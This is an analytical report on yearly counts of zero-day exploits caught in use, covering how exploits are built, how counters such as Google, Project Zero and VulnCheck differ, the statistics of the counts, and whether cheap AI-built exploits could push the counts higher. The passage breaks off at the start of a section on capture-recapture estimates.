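# Zero-day exploits caught in the wild: the yearly counts, what limited them, and whether AI removes the limit

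## How a software flaw becomes a working attack

A zero-day is a mistake in software that attackers exploit before a patch is public. The name refers to the zero days the software's maker has had to fix the mistake. Intelligence services, government customers of spyware companies and, less often, criminal groups use zero-days to get into phones, computers and company networks, even those with every update installed. Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes a yearly count of the zero-days that defenders catch in use. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that the count stayed between about 60 and 100 in each of the five years to 2025.

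In 2026 AI models became able to build working exploits cheaply. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) discusses early results, including two crude attacks on a browser in a test setting without its usual protections. If the cost of building exploits kept the yearly count in its band, the count should now rise above it. Whether it has done so depends on what work is needed to turn a mistake in a program into an attack on a real target, and on which part of that work was scarce.

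### Flaws, exploits and the lists that record them

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another user's files or running commands without a password. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Google counts a vulnerability as a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploits it before a patch is available, so it does not count a flaw that a researcher privately reports to the vendor. People in the exploit trade use the term more broadly, for any secret flaw for which they have a working exploit, whether or not anyone has used it.

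Once the vendor has disclosed or patched a flaw, it is an n-day, and attackers can still exploit it on systems that haven't been updated. For example, attackers reportedly exploited a login flaw in SonicWall's remote-access appliances as a zero-day before the company patched it in January 2025. Late that year, Google's group collected a new exploit for the same flaw, which was by then an n-day.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, a numbering authority assigns each vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2025-40602, then fills in a record with a description and at least one public reference. The authority may be the vendor itself, an open-source project or a research group. The record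 establishes that a flaw exists, but it is not evidence of an attack. By the end of 2025, the security firm VulnCheck, whose figures Pesoli and colleagues cite, could confirm attacks on only about 1 percent of that year's CVEs.

CISA and VulnCheck each keep a list of flaws known to have been exploited. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, which requires US federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws on CISA's list by set dates, distinguishes that list from the National Vulnerability Database, which covers every publicly known flaw with a CVE identifier. To add a flaw, CISA requires a CVE identifier, a clear remedy (usually an update) and reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. A failed attempt also counts, even against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing a demonstration does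 not count. The list includes both zero-days and n-days, so its length is not a zero-day count. It also omits any flaw that a vendor fixes silently without a CVE record. In March 2024, SonicWall fixed a second flaw in the same appliances this way, and the exploit that Google collected used that flaw too.

### The stages of the work

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) describes exploit development in detail. RAND, a US research institute, obtained the records of a private group of exploit developers, which it named BUSBY, and studied 207 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016. Suppose such a developer wants to attack a web browser through a memory-safety flaw, which is a mistake in how a program handles its working memory. For example, the program might write past the end of the space it reserved, or keep using a piece of memory after giving it up.

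The developer begins by searching the code for flaws, either by reading it or by running a fuzzer, a program that feeds the browser huge numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it crash. The developer then traces the crash to the faulty code and works out how to trigger it every time. The result is a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw is real. Bug hunters who report to vendors for a reward often stop here.

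A crash is often useless to an attacker. RAND's interviewees estimated that anywhere from 0.5 to 50 percent of crashes or triggered bugs turn out to be usefully exploitable. The highest estimate came from a researcher whose search method filtered out many useless bugs beforehand. Attackers hope to find a primitive, which is a small, reliable capability such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. Some flaws provide a capability that is not useful on its own. BUSBY's researchers once found a flaw that would run any program stored in a particular location, but they needed other flaws to store a program there. Exploit developers keep such flaws on file and recheck them after new releases, because a change in the code can make a useless flaw usable, or the reverse.

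The next step is weaponisation, which means turning the flaw into an exploit reliable enough to use on real targets. The proof of concept may work on only one version of the browser, so the developers have to make it work on whatever the target runs. Some teams list the versions and configurations and test the exploit about 1,000 times on each. On a machine in daily use, heavy load or a different language pack can still change the layout of memory and make the exploit fail, and some exploits allow only one try.

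The developer must also get past mitigations, which are built-in protections that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. (CISA uses the word to mean a temporary step that users take to prevent exploitation.) One common mitigation shuffles the layout of memory so an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Another, the sandbox, confines the part of the browser that handles web pages, so an attacker who takes over that part still has little access to the rest of the machine.

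An attacker needs another flaw, and sometimes two, to escape the sandbox. An exploit chain is a set of exploits used in sequence because no single flaw gives enough access. Charrier and colleagues describe a chain that exploited a flaw in Chrome's page-rendering process, then one in the software for the device's graphics chip, and then one in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each zero-day in a chain adds one to the yearly count, even though the victim suffers a single attack. A chain is also less reliable than the individual exploits in it. If three exploits each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain works about 73% of the time.

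The finished exploit goes to an operator, who often works for a different organisation from the developer and whose skill affects whether it succeeds. Each use risks exposure, and once defenders detect an attack, the vendor normally patches the flaw quickly, so Lidestri and Rowe call such attacks perishable. An exploit can also expire unused, either because a second party independently finds the same flaw (rediscovery) or because a programmer happens to rewrite the faulty code. If one link is lost, the chain stops working until the developer finds a replacement.

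### Which stages needed rare skill

RAND reports estimates of 300 to 3,000 top researchers worldwide who write reliable, high-quality exploits. An intermediate group can attack easier targets, often with tools that others made. Bug hunters, who find flaws but do little beyond that, outnumber the top researchers by at least ten to one on most estimates. According to RAND, bug hunting can be taught. Books and talks on exploit writing are also easy to find, but many people who study them never learn to write a fully functional exploit for a new flaw.

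Rare skill was therefore needed most for weaponising flaws in hard targets and chaining them together. But many of the developers RAND describes considered finding flaws more resource-intensive than exploiting them, and BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. If finding flaws is still the harder part, making exploits easy to build removes the smaller share of the work. However, these developers already had the rare skill, and they made that judgement before many of today's mitigations existed.

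A command-injection flaw in a network appliance is far easier to exploit. These appliances, also called edge devices, are routers, VPN gateways and security products that sit between an organisation's network and the internet. The appliance's web page passes a visitor's text to the operating system without proper checks, so the system treats part of the text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to predict how memory is laid out. RAND classes command injection as generally reliable, and heap overflows (a common memory-safety flaw) and flaws that depend on exact timing as less reliable. Charrier and colleagues call injection flaws in such appliances "rudimentary avenues for initial access".

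Some appliance attacks do need a chain of exploits. The SonicWall exploit combined the two n-days with a zero-day that gave full control of the device. Google saw the zero-day used only in that combination, so the attack it observed depended on the device's owner having missed earlier updates.

RAND's evidence leans towards flaws that are difficult to exploit. Ablon's slide presentation of the RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, lists 110 cases of memory corruption among BUSBY's vulnerabilities and only three of command injection. But memory-safety flaws made up roughly 35 percent of Google's 2025 count, so for a good part of the yearly count, building the exploit may never have been the main expense.

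### What the yearly count is made of

Three quantities multiply to give the number that Google and others publish:

**caught count = usable zero-days held × share used that year × share of those detected and disclosed**

A "held" zero-day here is a secret flaw with a working exploit, which is the trade's wider meaning. The number held includes those that attackers acquire during the year, and each flaw counts once even if two groups have it. The equation is true by definition, but it shows how little can be inferred from the total. As an invented example, if attackers hold 400 zero-days and use half of them, and 40 percent of those used are caught, the count is 80. It is also 80 if they hold 4,000 and use 5 percent, with the same share caught.

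The difficulty of turning a flaw into an exploit directly affects the number of exploits held. It can also affect the other two terms indirectly, because an attacker who can easily replace an exploit has less reason to save it or use it carefully.

### Four explanations of the band

A shortage of skilled labour would limit the number of exploits held. One team told RAND that each of its researchers produces about four working exploits a year. At that rough rate, 300 to 3,000 top researchers would produce 1,200 to 12,000 exploits a year, far more than anyone catches. Labour could still have governed the count, because doubling the number held doubles the count if the two shares stay constant. If this explanation is right, cheap exploits should push the count out of its band, above all in browsers, phones and operating systems, and groups without expert staff should start using exploits.

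Attackers may instead have had all the zero-days they needed. That would limit both the share of their zero-days they used and the number they held, since nobody builds exploits they have no use for. In about half the cases where BUSBY left an exploitable flaw without an exploit, the reason was that it already had plenty of coverage in that code. Pesoli and colleagues add that attackers choose the cheapest reliable path, which may be a stolen password or an n-day. Cheap exploits would then increase attacks on n-days while leaving the zero-day count roughly flat. In *Google*, a news report for The Record, Greig (2026) quotes Google researchers who think attackers may find AI more useful for weaponising n-days than for discovering zero-days.

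An article in IT Brief New Zealand suggests the opposite. If AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw, a secret exploit loses value sooner, which gives its holder a reason to use it quickly. The share of exploits used in attacks could then rise even if attackers had no new need for them. This argument about incentives still needs support from attack records.

Harder targets would also reduce the number of exploits held, because fewer flaws would yield a usable exploit and chains would need more flaws. RAND's data give this explanation mixed support. When vendors protected one region of memory, the stack, around 2007, BUSBY's developers switched to another, the heap, and kept producing memory-corruption exploits at the same rate. But longer chains can raise the count of zero-days, since each flaw counts separately. Charrier and colleagues give this as one reason mobile zero-days rose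 from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. If mitigations mainly add work, making exploits easier to build should increase zero-days most in the best-protected products. If mitigations close off routes altogether, the number in those products should change little and attackers should move to less protected ones.

Limited detection affects the last term. Charrier and colleagues say that their figures cover only detected and disclosed zero-days, and that most edge devices cannot run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers. If defenders always caught one zero-day in ten, doubling the number in use would double the number caught, so a low detection rate alone would not hold the count flat. Limited detection would cap the count only if investigators could handle only so many cases, or if attackers became harder to detect as they became more active. Cheap exploits would then produce more attacks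 but the same count, at least until detection improved. Careless newcomers could instead raise the count by getting caught more often.

If the yearly count stayed flat after exploits became easy to produce, that could mean either that attackers didn't need more of them or that defenders weren't detecting the additional ones. To tell which, investigators would need other evidence, such as whether intrusions with no identified point of entry became more common.

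## Zero-days caught in use each year, 2014 to 2025

Most of the published yearly counts come from teams that now belong to Google. Since mid-2014, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has kept a public list of zero-days caught in use. Mandiant, a security firm that investigates break-ins, published its own counts up to 2022, using its investigations and outside reports it considered reliable. After Google bought the firm, Mandiant and Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed attackers, merged their records and removed the duplicates. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) contains the first combined figures. Google's Threat Intelligence Group has continued that series, which is the source of the range of 60 to 100 a year.

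The table below compares the counts. For the Project Zero column, *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) sorted the list's 380 entries by the year of the patch. The Mandiant figures come from Sadowski's *Zero Tolerance* (2022), Sadowski and Charrier's *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way* (2023) and, for 2020, CPO Magazine. The latest combined figures come from Charrier and colleagues, except the 2022 figure, which comes from SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*.

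| Year | Project Zero's list | Mandiant | Google combined, as first published | Google combined, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11 (from mid-year) | | | |
| 2015 | 28 | | | |
| 2016 | 25 | | | |
| 2017 | 22 | | | |
| 2018 | 12 | | | |
| 2019 | 20 | 32 | 33 or 34 | |
| 2020 | 25 | 30 | 33 or 34 | |
| 2021 | 69 | 81 | 106 | 100 or fewer (implied) |
| 2022 | 40 | 55 | 62 | 63 |
| 2023 | 56 | | 97 | 100 |
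| 2024 | 32 | | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | 40 | | 90 | 90 |

The yearly count depends heavily on who is counting. For 2022, the three counters found about 40, 55 and 62, although they use much the same definition. A fourth list, ZERO-DAY.cz, maintained by the company Cybersecurity Help, has 892 entries for 2006 to 2025. Jibunoh and colleagues found 354 of Project Zero's 380 flaws on it, along with more than 500 others, some from before 2014. The band of 60 to 100 therefore describes only one counter's results. Project Zero's yearly counts for the same five years range from 32 to 69.

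Figures for 2026 are not yet comparable. Greig reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, but those totals include n-days.

### The step up in 2021

All the counts jumped in 2021. Project Zero's went from 25 to 58 as first published, Mandiant's went from 30 to 80, and the combined figure roughly tripled. Mandiant identified a little over 200 zero-days from 2012 to 2021, almost two-fifths of them in 2021.

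The counts fell in 2022 but did not return to their old level. Mandiant counted 55 that year, still almost double its figure for 2020. Project Zero's list averages 22 flaws a year from 2015 to 2020 and 47 from 2021 to 2025. Neither period has a clear upward trend, so the record looks more like two plateaus than steady growth. Mandiant's Sadowski predicted in 2022 that the yearly number would keep rising, although he also saw signs that the pace had slowed in the second half of 2021. Sadowski and Charrier repeated the forecast a year later, allowing for some fluctuation, but no year since 2021 has clearly exceeded that year's count.

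Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, attributed the 2021 jump mainly to better detection and disclosure rather than to more attacks. If that is right, the counts from before 2021 missed a larger share of the zero-days in use, and only about five years of data can be used to estimate the range that yearly counts fall within.

### How the totals change after publication

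Every total is provisional, because investigators keep discovering that an earlier break-in used a flaw before its patch came out. Google's combined figure for 2023 was 97 when first published, 98 a year later and 100 by March 2026. Its figure for 2024 rose from 75 to 78. Project Zero made a larger correction for 2021, from 58 to the 69 given in *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023).

The three flaws that Google added to its 2024 count seem to have been in products that organisations use, such as firewalls and business software. The first version of the count, which Greig reported in 2025, included 33 flaws in these enterprise products out of 75. The revised version includes 36 out of 78, so the number in consumer products stayed at 42. Three flaws are weak evidence, but one would expect late additions like these if break-ins through poorly monitored equipment take longer to discover.

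Google has apparently lowered its figure for 2021. Stone and Sadowski (2024), in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, called the 106 zero-days of 2021 the record. Two years later, Charrier and colleagues called the 100 of 2023 the record and placed all of the last five years between 60 and 100. Both statements can be true only if Google has since cut the 2021 figure to 100 or fewer. Charrier and colleagues do not explain the change. Merging two teams' records involves judgements about duplicates. For example, Stone and colleagues concluded with high confidence that a Chrome flaw and an Apple flaw from 2023 were the same bug, although they had separate CVE identifiers. Changes in such judgements may explain the lower figure.

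If revisions raise the 2025 figure as they raised the 2023 and 2024 figures, it will end at about 93. The top of the band also depends partly on when exploits are discovered. One more exploit from 2023 discovered late would raise that year's count above 100, without any change in what attackers were doing in 2025 or 2026.

### What changed inside the total

Google divides its combined count into enterprise products and end-user products (the phones, computers, browsers and other applications that individuals use). The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from Stone and colleagues and predate the later revisions.

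| Year | Enterprise | End-user | Enterprise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 81 | 24% |
| 2022 | 22 | 40 | 35% |
| 2023 | 36 | 61 | 37% |
| 2024 | 36 | 42 | 46% |
| 2025 | 43 | 47 | 48% |

The number of zero-days exploited in enterprise products almost doubled between 2022 and 2025. The number in end-user products fell by half in 2022 and has fluctuated since, without returning to its 2021 level. Changes in the end-user number account for most of the swings in the total. Attackers' targets changed a lot even when the total was steady.

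Project Zero's list shows little of this change because its yearly figures closely follow Google's end-user column. The list also has a different mix of flaws. Jibunoh and colleagues classify 30 of its 40 entries for 2025 as memory corruption, whereas memory-safety flaws made up about 35 percent of Google's wider count.

About half of the 43 enterprise zero-days in 2025 were in security and networking products. Charrier and colleagues count 14 on edge devices but think the true number is higher. The attacks also spread across more vendors. Microsoft, Apple and Google products accounted for 75 percent of Mandiant's count in 2021 and for 37 of 55 flaws (67 percent) in 2022. In 2025 they accounted for 44 of Google's 90 (49 percent), going by the vendor figures in SecurityWeek's *Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises* (Kovacs, 2026). Twenty vendors had just one zero-day each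 that year. Many small vendors are new to handling such attacks, and Stone and colleagues describe them as learning to respond quickly while trying to write a patch that fixes the flaw.

#### Browsers and operating systems

Browser zero-days declined the most. Stone's review of 2021 lists 25 among Project Zero's original 58: 14 in Chrome, 7 in Apple's browser engine and 4 in Internet Explorer. Google's combined count had 19 in 2023 and a third fewer in 2024. In 2025 browsers made up less than a tenth of the total, or at most eight flaws. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser makers' protections are working, but also say that attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count too.

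Some direct evidence suggests that the protections work. In 2022, Google announced MiraclePtr, which targets use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has given up. These errors then made up about half of the known exploitable flaws in Chrome. In 2023, for the first time since Google began seeing Chrome zero-days, attackers exploited no flaw of that type in Chrome. They still used eight Chrome zero-days that year, one fewer than in 2022. Attackers had moved to the browser's JavaScript engine and to third-party components, some of which appear in several browsers.

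Microsoft had a similar experience with Windows. In 2019, three-quarters of the Windows zero-days on Project Zero's list were in a single component, Win32k. Microsoft then worked increasingly to protect it, and by 2021 Win32k's share was down to a fifth. But the number of Windows zero-days did not fall. Project Zero listed 10 in 2021, and Google's wider count had 17 in 2023, spread over many components. Stone and colleagues point out that attackers now have to research and build exploits for far more parts of the system to keep the same capability.

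Up to 2023, better protection had more effect on which flaws attackers used than on how many they used. The fall in browser zero-days since then may be the first case of protection lowering the number in a whole class of products, unless attackers have just become harder to catch there. Zero-days in operating systems, including those on phones, went from 33 in 2023 to 31 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Attackers used some of those 39 to break out of browsers. Charrier and colleagues found that all the browser sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 exploited flaws in the operating system or the hardware rather than in the sandbox's own code.

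#### Who used them

Google named a likely user for 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted in 2025, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Google attributed 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware and the exploits that install it, 15 to state espionage groups and 9 to criminals seeking money. In 2023 it had attributed 58 of 97, with 24 to spyware vendors, 24 to state groups and 10 to criminals.

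Charrier and colleagues stress that 2025 was the first year they attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to traditional state groups. The difference was three flaws, while 48 were unattributed, and the two categories had already tied in 2023. The categories also overlap in practice. A Google engineer told The Record that most of the vendors they track sell mainly to states, and the 13 zero-days Mandiant attributed to state-sponsored groups in 2022 included three from commercial vendors' tools. The figures do establish that a government could use zero-days without its own exploit developers by buying from a vendor.

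Chinese groups used more zero-days than any other state's groups in most of these years. Mandiant attributed at least eight to them in 2021 and seven in 2022. Google attributed 12 to them in 2023, five in 2024 and at least ten in 2025. North Korean groups matched the Chinese total of five in 2024, but Google attributed none to them in 2025. Criminals used ten in 2023, five in 2024 and nine in 2025. The criminal group FIN11, or hackers associated with it, used zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025, often in file-transfer products.

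The number of zero-days that Google attributes to a single kind of user varies more than the total. It can halve or double from one year to the next, partly because users change their behaviour and partly because investigators identify more users in some years.

Each flaw counts only once, so the total can also stay level while the number of attacks or victims rises. For example, a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool added one to the 2022 total, even though at least three sets of suspected Chinese attackers, a Russian military intelligence group and a criminal network that spread malware by email exploited it before there was a patch.

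### Is the band surprisingly narrow?

Random events produce fairly steady yearly totals even when nothing limits them. House fires in a large town are a rough example. Their number is similar from year to year because many households each run a small risk. A zero-day count that stays between 60 and 100 for years therefore does not necessarily mean that something is limiting it.

The simplest model of yearly counts is a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. The standard deviation of its yearly counts, which is their typical distance from the mean, equals the square root of the mean. Google's latest figures for 2022 to 2025 are 63, 100, 78 and 90, which average 82.75. A Poisson process with that mean has a standard deviation of about 9, and roughly 95 percent of its yearly counts fall between 65 and 101. Chance alone would therefore produce a range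 much like the one Google reports.

The usual check is to compare the actual spread with the spread that a Poisson process would give:

**dispersion statistic = sum of (each year's count − mean)² ÷ mean**

The four yearly counts vary more than a constant-rate process would lead one to expect, so the band is not surprisingly narrow. The counts are 19.75 below, 17.25 above, 4.75 below and 7.25 above their mean of 82.75. The squares of those distances add up to 762.75, and dividing by the mean gives about 9.2. For a constant-rate process, this statistic averages 3 with four years of data, and it would be 9.2 or more only about 3 percent of the time. The average equals the degrees of freedom, which is one less than the number of years because the mean comes from the same data. The variance of the four counts is 254, about three times the mean.

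Later revisions to the counts make little difference to this. The statistic is 9.1 with the first-published figures of 62, 97, 75 and 90, and adding 2021 at its original 106 makes the excess larger. On Project Zero's list, the variance for 2021 to 2025 is almost five times the mean. For 2015 to 2020 it was only about 1.4 times the mean, a ratio that chance could easily produce.

#### Why chains widen the spread

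The Poisson comparison assumes that each flaw turns up independently, but investigators who recover an exploit chain usually find several zero-days at once. In 2023, for example, four chains aimed at iPhones contained 12 zero-days between them.

Suppose that investigators catch an average of 30 chains a year, at random, and that each contains three zero-days. The yearly count of zero-days then averages 90. The number of chains follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean, 30. Because each chain adds three zero-days, the variance of the zero-day count is nine times as large, or 270, which is three times its mean. That matches the excess in Google's figures, but only because this example assumes that every zero-day belongs to a chain of three.

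But many zero-days turn up alone, especially in enterprise products. If 60 of the 90 came singly and the other 30 came in ten chains of three, the variance would be 150, or about 1.7 times the mean. Chains would then account for a third of the excess. Some of the rest may come from campaigns that used several flaws in one product. In 2021, Chinese groups exploited four flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, and an extortion campaign exploited four in Accellion's file-transfer product. The underlying rate may also have changed from year to year, because attackers used more zero-days or because defenders caught a larger share. The dispersion statistic cannot separate these causes.

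#### What the spread says about a ceiling

A fixed limit on how many cases investigators could handle would instead keep the yearly count steady. If they could confirm only 90 zero-days a year and always had more waiting, the count would stay close to 90, and its variance would be well below its mean. The totals of 63 and 78 are hard to explain with such a limit, unless the investigators' capacity also changed from year to year.

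A limit further back, on the number of exploits that attackers hold, would barely affect the spread of the yearly counts. In the earlier invented case, attackers hold 400 zero-days, use half and have 40 percent of those caught, so each exploit has a one in five chance of appearing in the count. Even if a shortage of skilled developers fixed the number held at 400, and each exploit's fate was independent of the others', the count would average 80 with a variance of 64. That variance is four-fifths of the mean, and four yearly counts are too few to distinguish it from the variance of a process with no ceiling.

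The spread in the yearly counts gives some reason to doubt a hard cap on investigations, but it does little to distinguish between the other explanations. Charrier and colleagues see a trend towards stabilisation in the figures, which is a fair description of the range. A steady number of exploit developers, steady demand from attackers, a steady supply of exploitable flaws or a steady chance of detection could each have helped to produce that stability.

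The same arithmetic indicates how large a rise would have to be to suggest a change in the underlying rate. If zero-days came independently at the average rate of the last four years, a new yearly total above about 103 would be unusual. But the real counts vary more than independent arrivals would, and four years give only a rough idea of how much more. Allowing for both, and assuming that yearly totals follow a bell curve, the 95 percent range for one more year is about 26 to 140. A total of 110 or 120 would be outside Google's band but would not by itself be strong evidence that the rate had changed.

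## What the yearly counts leave out

A zero-day enters a yearly count only if someone notices the attack. An investigator then has to recover the exploit, or enough traces of it to identify the flaw it used, and establish that the attack came before the patch. Finally, the vendor or the investigator has to announce that attackers used the flaw. If any of these steps fails, the attack is not counted.

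### Where cases drop out

Some attackers tell their victims about a theft, but a spy who wants to stay inside a network has no reason to. In late September 2025, executives at many organisations received emails from people who claimed to have stolen data from their Oracle business software. Charrier and colleagues traced the thefts to zero-day attacks that had begun by 9 August, weeks before a patch was available, and found suspicious activity from as early as 10 July.

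Phone attacks have become harder to notice. Many older attacks required the victim to visit a web page or open a link, which the victim or a security tool might spot. A zero-click exploit instead runs when the phone processes an incoming message or call, sometimes before any notification appears. Nobody publicly disclosed a zero-click attack in 2022, but Stone wrote that Google knew of several attackers who were using them.

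Researchers may recover an exploit and still not count it as a zero-day. Between July 2024 and February 2025, suspicious image files turned up on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Google's researchers found that the images exploited a flaw in Samsung's image software. They have not confirmed that anyone used it before the patch, so they don't class it as a zero-day. In other cases, researchers find only part of the attack. In November 2021, Microsoft patched an Exchange flaw that works only for an attacker who has already logged in. Stone reasoned that the attackers must have had at least one more zero-day, although a stolen password might also have let them log in. Nobody has disclosed a second flaw from that attack.

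The yearly counts also miss some zero-days even after someone has detected their use. Stone (2020) describes people reporting a flaw to its vendor as an ordinary bug, without mentioning that attackers are using it. The vendor fixes the flaw, but it is never listed as an exploited zero-day.

Defenders are much better at catching attacks on some products than on others. Of the 20 zero-days on Project Zero's list for 2019, 11 were in Microsoft products and one was in Android. Stone thought the gap probably reflected better detection on Windows, where security companies have worked longest and can install their own monitoring tools. Phones restrict such tools, and most edge devices cannot run them. From mid-2014 to the end of 2021, Project Zero listed only two zero-days in messaging apps and none in cloud services, although both are obvious targets for spies.

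### Missed attacks in old records

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, describe a way to find zero-day attacks that nobody noticed at the time. They used data from 11 million Windows computers whose owners had agreed to share it with Symantec, an antivirus company. The data included a history of the program files each computer had downloaded since February 2008.

The researchers started with flaws that were already public and looked up the malware Symantec had linked to each one. They then searched the download history for the digital fingerprints of the malicious files that Symantec's software had since detected. If a computer had downloaded one of these files before the flaw became public, someone had used the flaw in a zero-day attack.

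They found 18 such flaws, made public between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. Bilge and Dumitras treat these durations as lower bounds, because some attacks may have begun before the download history did. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which helps explain why the attacks escaped notice.

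All 11 newly identified zero-days already had CVE identifiers, so the flaws were public even though the early attacks on them were not. Even a complete catalogue of flaws would therefore give too low a count of zero-days. The automated search could not find flaws that remained secret, and it missed many attacks that came through web pages or used files other than programs. Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-days for the same four years, and the search missed about eight of those per year.

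Long delays also mean that a rise in attacks shows up late in the count. When Google Project Zero published its list, it put the average time to patch a flaw under attack at 15 days, so most of a 312-day attack would pass before the vendor knew of it. If every zero-day went unnoticed for exactly 312 days, the 2026 count would include only those first used by about 22 February 2026. The 312-day average comes from Windows malware of about 15 years ago, and current delays may be much shorter, especially when attackers hit many victims at once.

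### How much of the 2021 jump was better detection?

Stone argues that better detection and disclosure explain most of the 2021 jump, based partly on who reported the flaws. Apple began labeling exploited flaws in its security notices in November 2020, and Android did the same in January 2021. Of the 58 zero-days that Project Zero first listed for 2021, 12 were Apple or Android flaws from anonymous reporters. Without the new labels, the public would probably never have learned that attackers had used those 12.

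The 2021 count would still have been 46 without those 12, compared with 25 in 2020. Vendors also found 17 zero-days in their own products, up from five. If nobody else would have found the 12 additional zero-days that vendors found, labels and vendors' own discoveries would explain 24 of the increase of 33. The other nine could be due to more attacks or to new detection work elsewhere, since the number of credited reporters doubled from 10 to 20. Vendors may also have found more because there was more to find, and Stone thought that attackers had been investing more in zero-days for several years.

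Labels would also help to explain why the count stayed high. Once Apple and Android had started labelling exploited flaws, every later count benefited.

Before 2021, the count depended on very few people. Project Zero's list for 2019 credits one Google researcher, Clément Lecigne, with seven zero-days and the security company Kaspersky with four, together more than half of the year's total. Discussing the 2020 figures, Stone told Duo that defenders seemed to be catching fewer and fewer of the zero-days in use, but a year later Stone saw progress. Stone had no measured detection rate for either judgement, because nobody knows how many zero-days attackers used.

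### How counting rules change the number

Google counted 90 zero-days for 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared that year. Attacks on 256 of them (28.96 percent) began on or before the day the CVE record came out. That is nearly three times Google's count, but VulnCheck warns that some of the 256 are not zero-days.

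Part of the difference comes from the date each counter uses. Google checks whether the attack came before the patch, while VulnCheck checks whether it came on or before the day the CVE record appeared, which can be late. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws first appeared in public advisories, were then attacked, and only later received a CVE record. If the patch came out with the advisory, Google would class such a flaw as an n-day.

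VulnCheck also issues CVE identifiers itself when it learns of attacks on a flaw that has none, so in those cases the attack comes before the record. It issued the identifiers for 81 of the 884 flaws, though not always for this reason. Even if all 81 were among the 256, removing them would leave 175, still almost twice Google's figure.

The 884 flaws on VulnCheck's list were in products from 518 vendors, and 163 of the flaws were in content management systems, mainly WordPress and its add-ons. VulnCheck's *Coverage Criteria* accept any public report of exploitation, including reports about unsupported products and flaws with no patch. By contrast, all 90 of Google's zero-days have patches.

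Google Project Zero's *0day "In the Wild"* has narrower rules. It generally includes only products that the team researches, and leaves out software that was no longer supported. jericho.blog's *Let's Talk About 0-days* (2022) points out that these rules exclude flaws in WordPress plugins, which may matter a great deal to businesses that use the plugins. The table compares the rules. The figure of 40 is Jibunoh and colleagues' tally, and the figure for CISA comes from VulnCheck.

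| List | Flaws for 2025 | When the first attack must come | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 40 | Before the vendor or the public knows of the flaw | Mostly the team's research targets |
| Google combined | 90 | Before a public patch | Enterprise and end-user |
| VulnCheck, early attacks | 256 | On or before the day of the CVE record | Any |
| VulnCheck, all | 884 | Any time | Any |
| CISA | 245 | Any time | Any with a clear remedy |

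Some cases are hard to classify under any rule. In October 2022 the chip designer ARM fixed a flaw in software for its phone graphics chips. A month later, Google found attackers using the flaw against Android phones, whose owners couldn't install the fix until April 2023. Project Zero had counted two earlier cases of this kind, in which nobody had told Android makers that the fix concerned security. Stone wrote that the team was still working out how to treat such flaws.

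The count can therefore depend more on the counting rule than on the year. Google's totals for 2022 to 2025 range from 63 to 100, while the three counts of early attacks for 2025 alone range from 40 to 256. VulnCheck's percentage also fluctuates. It was 23.6% in 2024 and, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 23.43% in the first half of 2026.

### More zero-days from the same number of attacks

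Mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, but longer exploit chains could have produced that rise without any more attacks. For example, three attacks would add 9 to the count if each chained three zero-days, and 15 if each chained five.

The count can also rise because investigators recover more of each chain. In a hypothetical example, they find five attacks on phones in each of two years, and every attack uses three zero-days. In the first year they recover two complete chains and only one flaw from each of the other three, which gives nine zero-days. In the second year they recover all five chains and count 15, even though attackers did the same thing in both years.

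Charrier and colleagues report both effects for 2025. Several chains contained three or more flaws, and researchers recovered more complete chains than before. They also report that attackers found new ways past phones' protections, so some of the increase may reflect more successful attacks. Without the number of separate attacks, we cannot tell how much of the rise came from each cause. Some attackers also needed fewer flaws because they settled for less access. The Samsung exploit used a single flaw to reach all the photos and videos on a phone.

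A higher count can be a good sign. Microsoft's Exchange server had five zero-days in 2021, but attackers used them in only two campaigns, one of which needed four. Stone would rather have a product that takes four zero-days to break into than one that takes only one. Faster detection can also raise the count, because defenders catch more zero-days and attackers have to replace the ones they lose.

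### Estimating what nobody caught

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many marked fish are in a second catch. Epidemiologists apply the same method, called capture-recapture, to two lists of patients. For zero-days, the simplest version would be:

**estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists**

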